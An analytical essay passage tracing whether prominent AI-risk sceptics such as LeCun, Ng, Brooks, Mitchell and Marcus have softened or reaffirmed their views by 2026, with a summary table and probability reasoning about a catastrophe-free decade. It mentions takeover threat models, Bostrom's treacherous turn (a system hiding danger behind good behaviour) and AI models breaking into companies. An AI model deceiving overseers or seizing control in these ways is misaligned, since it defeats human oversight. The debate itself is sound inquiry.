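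LeCun's confidence that AI can be controlled comes largely from his own proposal for objective-driven AI. He told The Hub that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". A moment later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

LeCun needs to be very confident, because at the debate he compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. One commenter on von Wendt's post recalled Tegmark putting the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. By that figure, if superintelligence has an even chance of arriving, the chance that it then causes extinction would have to be about 1 in 50 million. Airliners, after decades of work, still have fatal accidents more often than once in 50 million flights. LeCun's comparison with turbojets does not support a number that small, though it may be a good account of how engineers make things safe.

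He was much less confident about language models. In the same interview he called systems such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so if larger versions reached human level. He did not expect that to happen, and bet that such models would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems. The bet runs until June 2028. In late 2026 language models still dominated the field, and engineers had improved their reasoning and planning. If LeCun is right that these models are unsafe but wrong about their future, there is reason to worry.

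On a World Economic Forum panel while he was still at Meta, he again called current AI "not very controllable", according to the transcript, and expected something new to emerge within three to five years.

By October 2026 LeCun's tone was more reassuring. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity. The Korean report *Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction* (Park, 2026) adds that he thought companies could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He said developing AI was safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take over.

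LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception matters because those are two of the main skills that AI research requires. I. J. Good's argument begins with machines that can design better machines, and a system could be very good at that while knowing little about the physical world. LeCun's point about gradual progress is a better answer to Good, but gradual progress can still be fast.

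Earlier that month he had told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. One reason, he told Forlini, was that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He said its followers in the labs suffered from "paranoia", and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

Sceptics disagree about whether the warnings are good marketing. LeCun called the message "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while Mitchell had told The Hub that it was "great marketing" to say an AI system could destroy humanity. The risk does not depend on which of them is right about the commercial effect.

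LeCun has reaffirmed his dismissal. Since 2019 he has held that machines will have no drive to dominate unless people build it in, and that competent engineers will add safeguards. His case was also once helped by how far off superintelligence seemed, but that support has mostly gone.

### Ng's changing reasons

Ng's conclusion has been just as steady, but his reasons have changed more. In 2015 he thought dangerous AI was probably centuries away and did not know how to work on the problem. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed the extinction statement in 2023, he wrote on Twitter, "I don't get it". Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* reports that he was struggling to see how AI could cause extinction. He granted that it could produce bias, destroy jobs and concentrate power. He promised to look into the question and asked readers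 for arguments on both sides.

Six months later he gave the Senate an estimate that covered the next hundred years, so it no longer depended on superintelligence being centuries away. By September 2026 he was calling the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and stressing the industry's motives for spreading them.

Constantin notes that Ng had worked with both Amodei and Sam Altman earlier in their careers, so Ng may know more about their motives than most critics do. But a warning can be true even if it is insincere, so a motive for exaggerating is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk than Ng's original claim that dangerous AI was centuries away. If that claim were correct, there would be little to fear from AI even if the warnings were sincere.

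Ng made a concession by recommending research into how AI might cause a catastrophe. But he has not visibly changed his view of how large the risk is, so "reaffirmed" describes his position better than "softened".

### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they had "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

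One of these researchers predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper behind it had already been published. Language models fit both predictions, since their key paper came out in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

Brooks predicted that many developments would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and such a forecast is correct unless the development comes sooner. He took a risk in making these forecasts, because executives were promising much earlier dates, and his caution about robots has proved justified. But a list like this mostly tests whether someone can recognise hype about products, and is less useful for judging whether they would foresee an unusually fast advance.

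The forecasts still open in Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a shorter update from last summer, rank machines by comparison with animals and children:

- No AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" before 2030.
- No robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.
- No robot that understands its own existence, or people, as a six-year-old understands people before 2050.

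None of the dated forecasts in that update concerns superintelligence or extinction. Brooks says an AI system would have an ongoing existence if its days were not repeats of one another, as he says they are for all current systems. A system could outdo most mathematicians and still lack this. His scale is therefore somewhat reassuring only if a dangerous machine would need an ongoing existence like a mouse's. A machine pursuing a plan over months would need some way to carry the plan from one day to the next, but a file of notes might be enough.

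His best recent evidence for the gap between performance and competence comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. Requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. Cars that seemed to drive themselves depended partly on unseen people. The incident also shows that human oversight can fail when many machines need it at once.

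Brooks now wants engineers to surround language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", because models straight out of training produce plausible falsehoods. He is conceding that the products are unreliable, not that machines might take over. He has also reaffirmed his view that general competence will come slowly. These two updates are weaker evidence of his current view of extinction risk.

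### Mitchell and Marcus

Mitchell has slightly softened her view of how much harm AI can do without a will of its own. In 2023 she found it reassuring that AI systems had no agency or desires. By April 2026 she granted that they could have catastrophic effects even while role-playing. This implies that a machine that wants nothing can still be very dangerous, which is much of what Russell had argued with his coffee robot. The subtitle of *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026), an essay in the Yale Review, mentions "dangerous unknowns" in language models. She still rejects Hinton's claim that such systems want to survive, and she does not concede in either remark that they could cause extinction.

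Gary Marcus is harder to classify, because his 2018 criticisms of deep learning were about what it could do and did not dismiss the risk. In September 2026 he dismissed the specific claim that AI might kill everyone by 2030. He also conceded more than the others did, saying that superintelligence will "presumably" exist eventually and crediting Jacob Coxon with revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe.

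Marcus argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill everyone would still need a way to do it. He says he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain with any sophistication how it would, and he thinks such people underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work. His complaint is fair, because killing everyone is a very different task from killing most people, and anyone who assigns a high probability to extinction should address the difference.

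His objection does not cover every existential risk. People could permanently lose control of their future without a war or extinction, which was the danger Tegmark described in Toronto. And if superintelligence is coming eventually, surviving until 2030 would not rule out a later catastrophe.

### Etzioni, Dietterich and Horvitz

The later views of these three are less clear. By 2017 Etzioni had softened his opposition to regulation and was proposing rules for AI systems, but he still called the threat from superintelligence "too speculative" to justify general limits on research. Statements that old do not establish what he thinks in 2026.

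Dietterich and Horvitz had less to take back, since their 2015 article had already called for research on the risk. Dietterich may have refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he still considered the risk very small, but he could also have taken it seriously and disliked the questions. Horvitz evidently expected AI to matter a great deal when he co-wrote the 2024 article on a possible turning point, but that doesn't show whether he expected people to lose control of it.

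| Researcher | Early claim | Later claim | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Existential threats have to be "explicitly designed" (2019) | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) | Reaffirmed |
| Ng | Like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (2015) | "Much more science fiction than science" (September 2026) | Reaffirmed |
| Brooks | No need to worry for a few hundred years (2014) | No dog-like robot before 2048 (summer 2026) | Reaffirmed on capability |
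| Mitchell | Current systems have no agency (2023) | Systems could do catastrophic harm while role-playing (April 2026) | Softened |
| Marcus | Deep learning alone will not produce general AI (2018) | No extinction by 2030, though superintelligence will presumably come (September 2026) | No early dismissal to change |
| Etzioni | Intelligence is not autonomy (2014) | Threat still "too speculative" (2017) | Reaffirmed by 2017; current view unclear |
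| Dietterich | Risk very small and distant, but needs study (2015) | Refused a survey over its "AI-doomer" questions (2023) | Unclear |
| Horvitz | Same article as Dietterich (2015) | AI may bring a historic turning point (2024) | Unclear |

### A decade without a catastrophe

Those who reaffirmed their dismissals can point out that the warnings are now more than ten years old and the catastrophe has not happened. AI became far more capable than anything Bostrom's first readers had seen, and people now use it almost everywhere. It improved through a long series of systems that failed visibly, much as LeCun said it would. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 did limited damage, and their developers found out and changed their procedures. According to von Wendt, Mitchell argued in the debate that people have always been afraid of technology, and she could cite this decade as another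 example.

How much that matters depends on what the warnings predicted. Bostrom thought it only somewhat likely that machines would surpass human brains this century, and Gates expected machine intelligence to become a concern after a few decades. Neither forecast implied that a catastrophe was likely by 2026.

A decade without a catastrophe is good evidence against predictions of one within ten years, but hardly any evidence against predictions of one later this century. Suppose someone in 2014 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the danger was serious. If that view implied a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by now, its probability falls from 50 per cent to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.5), or 49.5 per cent. If it implied a 50 per cent chance, its probability falls to 33 per cent.

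The same calculation will soon count more heavily against some of the newer warnings. Anyone who now gives a 50 per cent chance of extinction by 2030 will have lost a good deal of credibility if people are still alive in 2031. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, would lose much less. If his figure were exactly 10 per cent, someone who thought his view 50 per cent likely to be right should lower that to about 47 per cent after a decade without extinction.

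Sceptics can fairly object that a warning compatible with decades of calm is very hard to test. Bostrom's treacherous turn makes testing harder still, because a system's good behaviour is only weak evidence against the theory. For the same reason, good behaviour cannot support the theory, so people who accept the treacherous turn need other evidence that a particular system is dangerous.

Some of the sceptics' own forecasts will be easier to check. LeCun's bet against language models ends in June 2028, and Brooks predicts that no machine will match a mouse before 2030.
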